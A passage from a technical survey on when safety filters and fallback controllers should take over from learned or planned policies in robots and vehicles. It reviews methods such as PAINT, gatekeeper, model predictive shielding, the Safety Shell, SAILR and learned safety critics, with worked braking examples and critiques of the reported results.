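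So a rescue that would have worked in the original episode can be much less reliable in general. But these alternatives are fixed lists of actions, and a policy that reacts to the other cars might do better. In a second task, growing a simulated tomato plant, the reported probability is 0.0 for every method that found any alternatives. Gajcin and Dusparic do not explain this figure, so little can be concluded from it.

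### PAINT: binary search during training

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) used binary search to train robots that must call a person when they get stuck. Their method, PAINT, deals with irreversible states, from which the robot cannot return to where it started without outside help. For example, a robot arm may have pushed an object off the table. No policy can undo this, so every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, which makes binary search valid in a deterministic world.

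During training, a classifier estimates whether the robot's current state is reversible. When the estimate falls below 0.5, the robot asks for help. A person resets the environment and labels the states the robot visited since the last reset. Binary search reduces the labels needed for T states from T to O(log T), so doubling the length of the run adds about one label. The labels improve the classifier, and the learning algorithm penalises actions that lead to irreversible states.

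Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks. Half-Cheetah is a two-legged running robot.

| Task | Irreversible event | Labels with PAINT | Labels at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Agent falls into a trench | 3,260 | 200,000 |
| Tabletop organisation | Mug lands outside a boundary | 1,021 | – |
| Peg insertion | Peg falls off the table | 2,083 | – |
| Half-Cheetah | Robot flips onto its back | 8,748 | 3 million |

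Each maze episode lasts 500 steps, so 200,000 states correspond to 400 episodes with about 8 labels each, close to the theoretical value of log₂ 500, which is about 9. The robot needed 80 resets in the tabletop task and 124 in the peg task, roughly one for every 25,000 steps.

The labels in these experiments follow simple rules. In Half-Cheetah, for instance, a state counts as irreversible once the robot has tilted beyond a certain angle. If the robot rolled back onto its feet, a reversible state would follow an "irreversible" one, and binary search could miss that reversible state. Real labels would also contain mistakes. Xie and colleagues simulated these in the maze by making 20% of the labels wrong in certain regions. They then took a majority vote over 10 neighbouring states for each query. The agent succeeded 60% of the time when the errors made trenches look reversible, and 80% when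 they made safe areas near the trenches look irreversible.

Xie and colleagues' published pseudocode contains a small error. When the midpoint is irreversible, the pseudocode keeps it in the search range, so the loop may never end. The version above avoids this by setting high to mid − 1.

Later work obtains such labels automatically. *REVERSAL-BENCH* saves the simulator state, tries recovery routines suited to the task and then restores the state so the episode can continue. In navigation, for example, it searches for escape trajectories at the limits of the robot's controls. If no routine brings the system back to a starting state, the benchmark labels the saved state irreversible. It calls the result a "strict lower bound on irreversibility", but it seems to be an upper bound, because a reversible state is labelled irreversible whenever the search misses a way back.

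*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark on error recovery in AI agents, avoids this mistake by using three categories. Recovery is "demonstrated" if a run has reached the target from the restored state, and "proven impossible" if there is a proof that no permitted sequence of operations can reach it. In all other cases it is "unknown", even after a long search. These categories are useful for the point of no return, which depends on every possible policy. For a fixed μ, the rollouts test that policy directly.

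### Searching with the escape planner

*Safety Metric Aware Trajectory Repairing for Automated Driving* (Tong, Dikic and colleagues, 2024) uses binary search to determine how long a car can follow its planned route before it has to evade an obstacle. Earlier methods estimated this time by assuming a standard manoeuvre such as full braking. They then used a separate planner to compute the actual escape, but sometimes no escape was possible.

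Tong and colleagues search the time between now and the predicted collision, running a planner for each candidate time. The planner constructs an escape trajectory that starts then, and a checker tests whether the car can drive it. If it can, the program keeps the trajectory and tries a later start, and if not, it tries an earlier one. They call the result the "feasible time to react". If the program runs out of computing time, it still has the last escape that passed the check.

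They compared this with their earlier method in two simulated scenarios. At a T-junction, the collision was 2.9 s away. The earlier method allowed the car to wait 2.6 s, but its planner then found no solution. The new method allowed 1.6 s, with braking of at most 1.86 m/s². In the other scenario, the car had to change lanes to avoid a damaged stretch of road 1.6 s ahead. The earlier method allowed 1.3 s but gave no escape the car could drive, and the new one allowed 0.8 s.

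The feasible time to react is best understood as a wait that is known to work. The planner improves a trajectory step by step and may miss an escape that exists, so a failure at one start time does not prove that a later start would fail. At the T-junction, Tong and colleagues list attempts at 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 s and report no failed attempt after 1.6 s. The required braking was also gentle, so the car may have been able to wait longer.

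Speed is a more serious problem. The search at the T-junction took 1.7 s on average, longer than the time available to react. In the second scenario it took 0.5 s, leaving 0.3 s of the 0.8 s available to react. Tong and colleagues attribute the slowness partly to Python and expect a C++ version to be much faster.

### When states cannot be restored

An evaluator cannot return real robots or real traffic to an earlier state, and some simulators have no save function. If the system is deterministic and can start again from the beginning, the evaluator can repeat the recorded actions up to step t and then hand over control. *REPOT* (2026), a method for repairing plans generated by a language model, uses this kind of replay to reach the last valid state before an error. Reaching step t takes t steps, so testing every step of a 1,000-step episode would take about 500,000 steps just to get to the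 starting points. In a random environment, replay works only if the evaluator can also reproduce the noise.

A partial restoration may be possible for software agents. *RippleCP* (2026), which studies checkpoints for coding agents, saves the workspace files and the transcript of the agent's work, but not the state of running programs. This is enough as long as the outcome does not depend on a program that was running at the time. Restoring a checkpoint is also slow, taking 9.7 s on average, so the restorations alone would take about eight hours for 3,000 rollouts run one after another.

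The evaluator can also rebuild the situation in a simulator from recorded data. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) caution in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* that simulated futures are only as reliable as the dynamics model that generates them. Near the deadline, a small error in the model can change the outcome. In the braking example, the car stops 1 m before the obstacle after a takeover at step 17. If the real brakes slow the car at 7.5 m/s² instead of the 8 m/s² in the model, it needs 26.7 m to stop and hits the obstacle. The evaluator can allow for this by repeating the search with several plausible deceleration values and reporting the earliest intervention point found.

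If no simulator is good enough, the evaluator can collect new runs and trigger the takeover at a random step in each. This requires a harmless version of the event, such as a collision with a foam obstacle. The results give the average takeover risk for similar situations, such as those with the same speed and gap, and can also be used to train a model to estimate the risk. Random timing is important because if a supervisor took over only when the situation looked dangerous, the data would contain mostly difficult rescues and the intervention policy would appear worse than it is. Even with random timing, the average does not determine the last safe step of a particular recorded episode, because unmeasured details may have made that episode easier or harder to rescue than similar ones.

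## How can a running system compute how long it may wait?

The searches described so far start from an episode that has already ended in the event. A running system has to decide before it knows how the episode will end, so it has to apply the same test to a prediction. It simulates the tested policy continuing for a while and then the intervention policy taking over, and it looks for the longest wait after which the takeover still works. At step t, this is

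w*(t) = max { w ≥ 0 : predicted q(t + w) ≤ δ }

If the predictions are right and reach far enough ahead, t + w* is the last safe intervention point. Like the time to react, w* is measured from the present, so the system has to recompute it as the situation changes.

### gatekeeper

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, review three methods of this kind. The one that computes the wait explicitly is gatekeeper, a program from the University of Michigan that sits between a policy or planner and the controls. In its terms, the tested policy is the "nominal" policy and the intervention policy is the "backup" policy. At each update, gatekeeper does the following:

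1. It picks a switching time T_S and predicts where the tested policy would take the system in that time. This is the nominal segment.
2. From the end of that segment, it predicts what happens if the intervention policy takes over for a fixed time T_B. This is the backup segment.
3. It checks whether the combined trajectory is valid. A valid trajectory avoids the event throughout and ends in a terminal safe set, where the intervention policy can keep the system safe forever. For a car among stationary obstacles, this could be standing still.
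4. It repeats this for other switching times up to a search horizon T_H and keeps the longest valid one, T_S*.
5. If T_S* is above zero, the tested policy stays in control. If it is zero, the intervention policy takes over.

A short simulation is enough because of the terminal safe set. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) proves that a valid trajectory is safe for all later time, because the intervention policy never leaves the terminal set once it gets there. T_B must still be long enough to reach that set. The car from the earlier example needs 2.5 s to stop from 20 m/s. With T_B = 2 s, it would still be moving at 4 m/s at the end of every simulation, so no trajectory would be valid and gatekeeper would brake immediately.

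Suppose T_B is 2.5 s and T_H is 3 s. At the start, T_S* is 1.75 s, the same as the time to brake. Braking at that moment stops the car exactly at the obstacle, which Kim and colleagues' definition allows. If gatekeeper only tries multiples of 0.1 s, a switching time of 1.8 s fails and 1.7 s leaves a gap of 1 m, so it returns 1.7 s. The result falls by 0.1 s with every step and reaches zero at step 17, when the car brakes. The search in the recorded episode found the same step.

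gatekeeper starts with the longest switching time and works down, like the backward scan. Kim and colleagues point out that a computer can also test all the candidates in parallel. In one of their simulations, this cut the average computing time from 10.86 to 1.30 ms. The search cannot return more than T_H, so a result equal to T_H means "at least this long".

### Keeping the last valid plan

Sometimes an update finds no valid trajectory. *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints* (Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) describes a version in which the system then continues with the last plan that passed the check, including its planned switch.

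The system can be proved safe by induction. It starts with a valid plan, which is safe for all later time. At each update, it either adopts a new valid plan or continues with the old one, which is still safe because the system has been following it. Either way, it has a safe plan until the next update.

The walking robot from the previous section shows why the old plan matters. Its intervention policy is to freeze, which works at step 4 but would make it fall at step 3, when it is in mid-stride. Suppose it has committed to walking until step 4 and then freezing. At step 3, the planner proposes a new route, and gatekeeper finds no valid switching time for it. The robot can still safely follow its old plan. The pseudocode in Kim and colleagues' review would instead freeze it at step 3, because it switches to the intervention policy whenever a new search finds no valid switching time. The two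 versions agree if the tested policy and the predictions stay the same between updates, because the rest of the old plan is then one of the new candidates.

The proof assumes that the system follows its plan exactly and that the region known to be safe never shrinks. If a pedestrian steps onto a stretch of road that the car had classified as free, the old plan may no longer be safe.

Cherenson and colleagues also apply the method to limited resources. In their example, a drone flies without satellite navigation, so its position estimate becomes less certain over the flight, and the drone can correct the error only at visual landmarks. A plan is valid only if the drone reaches a landmark before the error exceeds a limit. The switching time then marks a point of no return much like the one in air navigation, with position error in place of fuel.

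### Looking one step ahead

Model predictive shielding (MPS) uses the same validity check but tries only one switching time, the next update. If a takeover at the next update passes the check, the tested policy may act. Otherwise the intervention policy takes over now. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the tested policy in control wherever MPS does, and sometimes for longer.

In the braking example, MPS and gatekeeper both brake at step 17. They differ when a takeover can fail at one step and work again later. Freezing the walking robot, for example, works at steps 0, 1, 2 and 4 but not at step 3. At step 2, MPS finds that freezing at the next step would fail, so it freezes the robot immediately. At the same step, gatekeeper finds that freezing at step 4 would work, so it lets the robot walk until then.

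A backup control barrier function (Backup CBF) adjusts the tested policy's actions instead of switching policies. It predicts what would happen if the intervention policy took over now and computes the smallest safety margin, h, along the way. It then limits how fast this margin may shrink. In a simple version, the limit is

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

where k is a constant. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink. Of all the actions that satisfy the limit, the filter applies the one closest to what the tested policy proposed.

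At the start of the braking example, immediate braking would leave a gap of 35 m, so h is 35 m. Driving on at 20 m/s reduces h by 20 m every second. With k = 1 per second, this is allowed until h falls to 20 m, after 0.75 s. The car then has to start slowing down, gently at first, although full braking would still work a second later. With k = 4 per second, the car starts to slow down at 1.5 s.

Kim and colleagues compared the three methods in two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot must travel down a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly comes through at twice the robot's top speed. The intervention policy drives the robot into a pocket in the side wall. With MPS and Backup CBF, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once and then drove to the goal, which also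 counted as a safe place to end up.

In the second task, a car drives along a motorway. Its intervention policy is to move to an empty lane further over, across a lane where another vehicle is moving. MPS and Backup CBF triggered the lane change even though the car's own lane was clear. With gatekeeper, the car drove straight on.

| Method | Hallway: tested policy's action unchanged | Hallway: goal reached | Motorway: tested policy's action unchanged |
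|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| MPS | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

These are averages over five trials per task, and the trials differed only in starting conditions. Panagou, one of the reviewers, also helped develop gatekeeper. Both tasks suit a method that can wait for a later opportunity.

Waiting longer also carries a risk that the table does not show. MPS lets the tested policy act only if a takeover will work at the next update, but gatekeeper may let the system pass through a stretch where no takeover would work, as with the robot in mid-stride. If the tested policy does something unexpected there, no takeover can save the system. This matters most for a learned policy, which may behave differently than it did in simulation if the real observations differ slightly from the simulated ones.

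### Last safe intervention time in the Safety Shell

*The Safety Shell* applies the same idea to a car with several driving systems. Each system plans a trajectory and has a "world model", its own picture of the surroundings and of how other road users will move. The architecture checks every trajectory against every world model. For each future time interval τ, it computes a risk by adding up the possible adverse events E, with each event's probability P multiplied by its severity S:

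R(τ) = Σ P_E(τ) · S_E(τ)

Let τ_U be the first interval in which the risk of the planned trajectory reaches a threshold. The last safe intervention time is

τ_L = max { θ < τ_U : R^θ(τ) < R_threshold for all τ and all world models }

R^θ is the risk if the car follows the planned trajectory until θ and then switches to an escape trajectory, which in the simulations was emergency braking along the planned path. If the planned trajectory never reaches the risk threshold, τ_L is infinite. If no switch keeps the risk below the threshold, τ_L is set to 0, which is also its value when the car can stay safe only by braking immediately. The car should brake in both cases, so sharing a value does no harm while driving, but anyone measuring lead times from logged values of τ_L would have to separate the two cases.

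The threshold was 0.25, which isn't directly comparable to the tolerance δ. Each collision's probability is multiplied by a severity between 1 and 2, depending on impact speed, so a single possible collision reaches the threshold at a probability of 25% for the mildest impacts and 12.5% for the most severe. The threshold also applies to each interval separately, whereas takeover risk covers the whole horizon. The probabilities are rough values derived from measures such as time to collision, and the experimenter set the threshold based on their sense of what was unreasonable.

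Each alternative driving system has a "consideration time", and the car may switch to that system once the last safe intervention time, τ_L, has fallen to this value. In one simulation, the preferred system misjudged the position of a pedestrian who was about to cross the road, while the second system saw the pedestrian correctly. Because τ_L was 1.6 s and the second system's consideration time was 1.5 s, the preferred system had one more step to correct its plan. It didn't, and 0.1 s later the car switched to the second system and continued safely. Emergency braking starts only if τ_L falls to 0.4 s and no suitable alternative is available.

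The simulations covered ten types of test at speeds of up to 25 m/s. When only the preferred system was faulty, a car without cross-checking crashed in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the fault, while a Safety Shell with two driving systems never crashed. When both systems had the same fault in their world models, the two-system version crashed in 72% of runs with a wrongly predicted vehicle and in all runs with a missed or misplaced object. Adding a third system without the fault prevented all of these crashes. The calculation can only use dangers that at least one world model contains, so if every system fails to detect a pedestrian, τ_L stays infinite until the impact.

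Late detection caused crashes too. In some tests, the second system noticed the object only 0.1 to 1.1 s before the expected impact. A car that travels at 25 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² has to start braking about 1.6 s before the expected impact, so even the earliest of these detections came too late for braking to prevent the collision.

### Should the system wait until the last moment?

An early takeover interrupts the task and may turn out to be unnecessary. When one driving system in the *Safety Shell* simulations falsely detected a pedestrian in the lane, a simpler design that switched straight to its fallback braked at 8 m/s² and did not finish the journey. The Safety Shell finished the journey, and its peak braking averaged 0.2 m/s².

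In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues make a theoretical case for filters that intervene as little as possible. Their perfect filter overrides an action only if the action could take the system out of the viability kernel, the set of states from which it can still stay safe forever. They prove that a policy trained and deployed with such a filter can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails.

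This is because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so the best safe policy remains available to the learner. The filter also replaces every unsafe action with a safe one, so the learner cannot gain anything by proposing unsafe actions. The result contradicts the common view that a safety filter necessarily reduces performance.

The proof assumes a perfect filter, which intervenes at the point of no return. A filter that waits as long as its own fallback allows may intervene earlier, so the proof does not always apply to it. In the car example, the point of no return is step 23, but gatekeeper with braking as its only backup takes over at step 17. If the best safe policy swerves at step 20, the braking filter prevents the agent from learning it. The theorem also does not cover how long learning takes, only its end result.

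Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated wheeled robot in two navigation tasks. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by a learned fallback and checked that the robot could come to a stop. It had no safety violations in five training runs per task. The other used a neural network's estimate of whether the state was safe. It had violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods. With both filters, final performance matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered methods.

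Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, argue for earlier and gentler intervention. When a filter overrides an action, the agent sees the result of the fallback action whatever it proposed. It therefore learns little about which of its own proposals were better, and frequent sudden switches can make learning unstable. Their method, AutoSafe, mixes the two actions instead:

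executed action = (1 − λ) · proposed action + λ · safe action

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

The margin m is 1 when the system is clearly safe and 0 at the safety boundary, so λ rises from 0 to 1 as the boundary approaches. The agent learns the parameter p, which determines how early λ rises. At half the margin, λ is 0.38 for p = 1 but only 0.007 for p = 10. As a last resort, AutoSafe still switches completely to the safe action if the system reaches the boundary.

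Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with SimplexRL, which switches abruptly to its fallback, in four simulated tasks with five training runs each. Higher returns are better:

| Task | SimplexRL: return | SimplexRL: violations | AutoSafe: return | AutoSafe: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 384.5 ± 127.9 | 0 | 477.7 ± 2.5 | 0 |
| Regulating blood glucose | −124.0 ± 4.1 | 0 | −131.2 ± 3.7 | 0 |
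| Flying a quadrotor drone | 17.5 ± 10.7 | 50.0 | 740.8 ± 27.2 | 0 |
| Steering a four-legged robot | 1880.5 ± 461.8 | 0.2 | 2015.2 ± 757.7 | 0 |

The advantage is very large for the drone, but abrupt switching did slightly better on glucose, and the difference for the four-legged robot is well within the variation between runs. In another experiment, the agent had to move the cart to a target up to 0.2 m from where the fallback would keep it. With abrupt switching, takeovers became less frequent at first. For the targets 0.1 and 0.2 m away, the decline stopped after about 20,000 steps, and the errors in the agent's value estimates rose sharply. This suggests that abrupt takeovers do most harm when the fallback works against the task.

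These results are consistent with the theorem, because SimplexRL is not a perfect filter and the experiments measure learning over a limited time. Oh and colleagues' robot also had an easier task than the drone. Graded intervention can also fail, because mixing two good actions may produce a bad one. If the tested policy steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, their average steers straight at the obstacle.

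A better fallback can also reduce how much progress is lost when the system intervenes. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) presents such a method. Ordinary model predictive shielding (MPS) might stop a robot in front of an obstacle. The dynamic version intervenes under the same condition but first looks for actions that make progress, such as steering around the obstacle, while keeping the ordinary fallback available. The agent also receives a large penalty whenever it triggers an intervention, so it learns from being overridden. Across 13 benchmarks, the paper reports 76% fewer interventions and 29% higher returns than with MPS.

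Some fallbacks are meant to ensure that the system reaches its goal. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a learned policy with a slower or less efficient fallback that provably reaches the goal and stays there. At each step, its CALF-Wrapper uses the learned policy's value estimates and a random number to choose between the two. The wrapper's settings trade performance against the reliability of reaching the goal. In four simulated tasks, it could reach the maximum observed success rate while performing well. But it does not prevent collisions or other violations on the way, or calculate a deadline for the takeover. No such deadline exists if the fallback can reach the goal from wherever the system ends up and there is no time limit.

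For a system that does have a deadline, the best approach is probably to calculate the deadline and start gentle corrections before it if they have little downside. The Safety Shell's consideration times follow this logic. At 20 m/s, braking at a more comfortable 3.5 m/s² has to start about 1.6 s earlier than emergency braking at 8 m/s². The car in the example would therefore have to begin this gentler braking 0.14 s after the start.

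### Subtracting delays and prediction errors

The computed switching time assumes that the takeover is immediate and the predictions are exact. A real system has to act earlier:

usable wait = T_S* − handover delay − allowance for prediction errors

Handover delay includes the time needed to compute the answer, to transfer control and for the brakes or steering to respond. A system that makes decisions only at fixed intervals also has to round the result down to the last decision before the deadline. For the car, these corrections add up quickly:

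| Assumption added | Usable wait |
|---|---|
| Immediate braking at 8 m/s², exact distance | 1.75 s |
| Braking starts 0.5 s after the decision | 1.25 s |
| The obstacle may be 2 m closer than measured | 1.15 s |
| The brakes may only achieve 7.5 m/s² | 1.07 s |
| The car makes a decision every 0.1 s | 1.0 s |

Subtracting the delay is correct if the tested policy carries on as predicted until the takeover takes effect. If the car does something else in the meantime, such as coasting, the simulation has to include that behavior.

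*The Safety Shell* suggests a margin of 0.1 to 0.3 s for actuation delays, and its simulations used 0.4 s. Even 0.4 s would be too little for the car with the 0.5 s delay. It would issue the brake command 33 m from the obstacle but need 35 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at almost 6 m/s.

Errors in predicting other road users are harder to allow for, because they grow with the length of the prediction. Frequent updates let the system shorten the wait when it notices that another car is behaving differently than predicted, unless the new information arrives after the last safe moment. As with uncertain brakes, one precaution is to simulate several plausible futures and use the shortest switching time.

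This takes much more computing time, especially if the tolerance is strict. A tolerance of 1% requires 300 rollouts per test, so testing 30 possible switching times takes up to 9,000 rollouts per update, and the car makes ten updates per second. A learned model that estimates the takeover risk directly from the current state would avoid most of this computation.

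## Can a learned model estimate whether a takeover would still work?

A safety critic is a function, usually a neural network, that predicts the probability of the event if a given policy acts from a given state. For the intervention policy μ, this probability is the takeover risk, and a network can estimate it in milliseconds without any rollouts. The exact critic starts from the same values as the earlier recursion for the best possible policy, but μ now chooses the actions:

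C_(n+1)(s) = 1 if s is a failure state, otherwise E[C_n(next state)] when μ acts

After H rounds, C_H(s_t) equals q(t). Developers can train a network to approximate C_H by running μ from many states and labeling each run 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. They can also train on single recorded steps, so that the value of each state matches the average value of the states that follow it. The second method needs less simulation, but an error in one state's value spreads to the states before it.

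To estimate the last safe intervention point in a recorded episode, the evaluator computes C at every step and takes the last step that comes before the event and has C ≤ δ. In the braking example, an exact critic outputs 0 through step 17 and 1 from step 18 on, so the estimate is step 17.

A running system has to determine whether the takeover can wait one more step. Developers therefore train a critic, C(s, a), to estimate the risk if the system takes action a now and μ takes over at the next step. At step 17, C(s) is 0 but C(s, keep driving) is 1, so the car has to brake immediately.

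Many critics replace the fixed horizon with a discount factor γ, so an event k steps away counts as γ^k instead of 1. A low γ can hide failures that happen many steps later. If the car brakes at step 18, it hits the obstacle 20 steps later. The critic's value is 0.82 with γ = 0.99, but only 0.12 with γ = 0.9. At a tolerance of 0.15, using the second critic would place the last safe step at 18, which is too late.

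### Predicting the agent's failure

A critic for the tested policy π predicts whether the agent will fail if it carries on. This differs from the takeover risk, and either can be high while the other is low. The table compares two tested policies in the braking example, one that never brakes and one that swerves successfully at step 20.

| Tested policy | Step | Risk if π continues | Risk if braking takes over | What to do |
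|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | 10 | 1 | 0 | Take over by step 17 |
| Never brakes | 19 | 1 | 1 | Too late for this fallback |
| Swerves at step 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | No takeover needed |
| Swerves at step 20 | 19 | 0 | 1 | Leave π in control |

For the first policy, the critic for π outputs 1 from the start, so it doesn't indicate when the deadline is. For the second policy, a takeover at step 19 would cause the crash it was meant to prevent.

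Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, use a critic for π to monitor robot arms that have learned a task from human demonstrations. Three scores measure whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene resembles the training data and whether the gripper is in a good position to grasp. A small network combines them into a single score h, which is positive while the task is on track. The critic estimates the lowest score over the rest of the run:

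Q(s, a) = min { h(s, a), γ · Q(next state, π's next action) }

If Q is negative, the program changes the proposed action in small steps, each in the direction that raises Q fastest. It stops when Q reaches zero or after ten attempts. Q is estimated for the case where π chooses every later action, so a positive value after the correction means that one corrected action followed by π should succeed. The critic for π therefore also estimates whether this one-action takeover would work, but not whether a longer rescue would work when no single corrected action is enough.

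Ahmed and Begum tested two tasks, picking up a sweet and moving an object to a bowl, shifting the objects by up to 5 cm and turning them by up to 30°. They report 200 simulated and 50 real runs per condition. The policy succeeded in 20–25% of runs on its own and in all runs with TAIL-Safe, which averaged fewer than one recovery per run. Some of the numbers can't be exact, since a 25% success rate in 50 runs, for example, would mean 12.5 successes. The paper also gives two detection times, 410 ms and 23 ms before failure. The robot acts every 50 ms, so the shorter time would leave no time for a correction.

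### Comparing a takeover with carrying on

An intervention rule can compare the risk of the proposed action with the risk of an immediate takeover. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, introduced a rule of this kind, called SAILR. It overrides the proposed action a if

C(s, a) − C(s) > η

where C(s) is the risk if μ acts now and η is a threshold. At step 17 in the braking example, the difference is 1, so the car brakes. At step 18, if we ignore discounting, both risks are 1 and the tested policy stays in control.

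This makes sense if the tested policy might avoid the obstacle in a way the fallback can't, such as by swerving. If it doesn't, the car hits the obstacle at full speed, when braking would have made the impact much milder.

The rule can also miss a gradual increase in risk. If each action raises the takeover risk by 0.05, no single action exceeds a threshold of 0.08, but after ten steps the risk has risen by 0.5. This accumulation appears in the guarantee, which in simplified form is

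risk with SAILR ≤ C(start) + (σ + η) / (1 − γ)

σ measures how far the critic's estimate can fall below the value given by its own recursion. If the critic is wrong by at most e in every state, σ is at most (1 + γ)e. The guarantee only requires μ to be safe from the starting states, not from every state the agent might reach.

With γ = 0.99, the last term is 100 times σ + η. To keep the added risk below 0.1, a developer who sets η to 0 needs a critic with an error of at most 0.0005 everywhere. In one experiment, Wagener and colleagues used a neural network with η = 0.08, which makes the bound at least 8. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that setting, and the evidence for safety comes from the experiments.

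SAILR also trains the agent to act safely without takeovers. In the training data, each takeover ends the episode with a penalty, so the agent learns to avoid actions that trigger one. If it learns this modified task almost perfectly, it is almost as safe on its own as with SAILR. However, it may never learn a good strategy that the takeover rule would override.

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. The first earned reward for moving quickly around a circle but had to stay within a strip narrower than the circle, and its fallback was to slow to a stop. All three versions of SAILR earned more reward, were safer after training and had fewer violations during training than the comparison methods. The second robot, Half-Cheetah, had to run while keeping one part of its body within a certain height range. SAILR reduced its violations during training by orders of magnitude.

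One version for Half-Cheetah used a simple height prediction instead of a critic. The agent had no violations during training but was consistently unsafe on its own afterwards. Wagener and colleagues suspect that in some states every available action triggered a takeover, so the agent could not learn to avoid takeovers in those states.

### Handing control back

After a takeover, the system also has to decide when the tested policy can resume. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, use two networks for this. The first, F, estimates whether the original driving policy would stay safe if it carried on. The second, G, estimates whether corrections to its output could bring the car back to a state from which the original policy is safe. The exact G satisfies

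G(s) = 1 if the original policy is safe from s

G(s) = 0 if s is a failure state

G(s) = β · max over actions of G(next state) otherwise

With β below 1, G is β^n if the fastest safe return to where the original policy is safe takes n steps. Requiring this return is stricter than requiring the agent to avoid a crash. In one of the paper's examples, a car on a motorway on-ramp could stay safe but could not get back to where the original policy was safe. The last step with G above zero can therefore come before the point of no return, after which a crash is unavoidable.

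The corrections start when F falls below 0.3 and G is at least 0.1, and they stop when F rises above 0.9. The gap between 0.3 and 0.9 prevents the corrections from switching on and off rapidly. If F is low but G is below 0.1, the corrections do not start, and the original policy keeps driving towards the predicted failure. A car would need a separate emergency manoeuvre for this case.

G combines the speed of recovery with its probability, so its threshold is not a risk tolerance. Guan and Li train G with a discount factor of 0.99, so a value of 0.5 could mean a guaranteed recovery in about 70 steps or a 50% chance of an immediate one. Their safety proof avoids this ambiguity by assuming that each action has only one possible outcome. It also assumes that F and G are exact and that disturbances never push the car beyond recovery.

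They tested the method in simulation on 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded urban driving. The other road users followed their recorded paths. For comparison, they retrained the whole driving policy with reinforcement learning.

| | Originally unsafe scenarios made safe | Originally safe scenarios still safe |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverability policy editing | 117 of 244 (48.0%) | 1,451 of 1,464 (99.1%) |
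| Retraining the whole policy | 45.5% | 871 of 1,464 (59.5%) |

Guan and Li report a 48% reduction in safety incidents, but that figure leaves out 13 previously safe scenarios that became unsafe. Counting those, the total fell from 244 to 140, or 43%. Retraining the whole policy led to far more incidents overall, because nearly 600 safe scenarios became unsafe.

The corrections switched on in 83% of the originally unsafe scenarios, or about 202. In the other 42, either F did not predict the failure or G was too low. Since only 117 scenarios became safe, about 85 remained unsafe even though G indicated that recovery was possible.

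In one scenario, a car was approaching a red light when another vehicle came in from the side, and the original policy crashed at 14.1 s. The edited policy avoided the crash with three short corrections, starting at 9.0, 11.4 and 12.9 s. When Guan and Li removed the first correction and kept the timing of the other two, the car crashed. Starting at 11.4 s was therefore too late for these short corrections, though a longer takeover might still have worked.

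*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to decide when to take over from a robot arm's policy and when to return control, while the policy is still learning. The program chooses among the learning policy, a correction towards a successful demonstration, and a scripted routine that uses estimated object positions. The chosen controller runs for a limited time, and then the program chooses again. The program learns the value of each option from the task reward, minus penalties for assistance and for long runs.

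These values measure expected task success, not the risk of a safety-critical event. The program selects the option with the highest value even if every option is likely to fail, so the values do not give a last safe intervention point. A person can still override the robot for safety.

In five real tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the trained policies succeeded in 89.67% of episodes on average, compared with 83.67% for the best comparison methods. People controlled the robot for 0.77% of training steps, but all forms of intervention took up 56.04%. In a ring-transfer task, the learning policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its own success rate rose from 0 to 88%.

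Lin and colleagues tested the value of learned timing by replacing the learned choice of when to use the scripted routine with fixed probabilities. Success fell from 88% to 75% in the ring task and from 85% to 80% in towel folding. With 60 evaluation episodes per task, the second difference is only three episodes. Without the scripted routine, success fell to zero in both tasks, so having a suitable fallback mattered more than choosing when to use it.

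### Why a critic can be wrong

The training data may contain few examples of μ acting in the late states that π reaches. If μ, the braking policy, drives from the start, it slows down early and is never 24 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. A critic trained on those drives must extrapolate to that state. Recordings of π include the late states but don't show what μ would have done in them. The best remedy is to run π and hand control to μ at many different times, especially near the estimated deadline.

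Wagener and colleagues avoided the problem for their circling robot by running the fallback from 10 million combinations of state and action on a regular grid, with about 15 values for each of the robot's four state variables and two action variables. This would be impossible for a robot that acts on camera images. Ahmed and Begum instead collected about 500 simulated runs per task, some with disturbances that pushed the robot towards the edge of the safe region. About 40% of the runs failed.

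Calibration is another problem. A critic is well calibrated if the event follows in about 1% of the cases where it predicts a risk of 1%. This is hardest near the deadline, where the true risk may jump from 0 to 1 in one step while a network's output changes gradually. An overall calibration score can hide errors there. Suppose 100 of 10,000 test states lie near the deadline, and the critic predicts a risk of 1% for them when the true risk is 30%. If it is perfect everywhere else, its average error across all the states is only about 0.3 percentage points.

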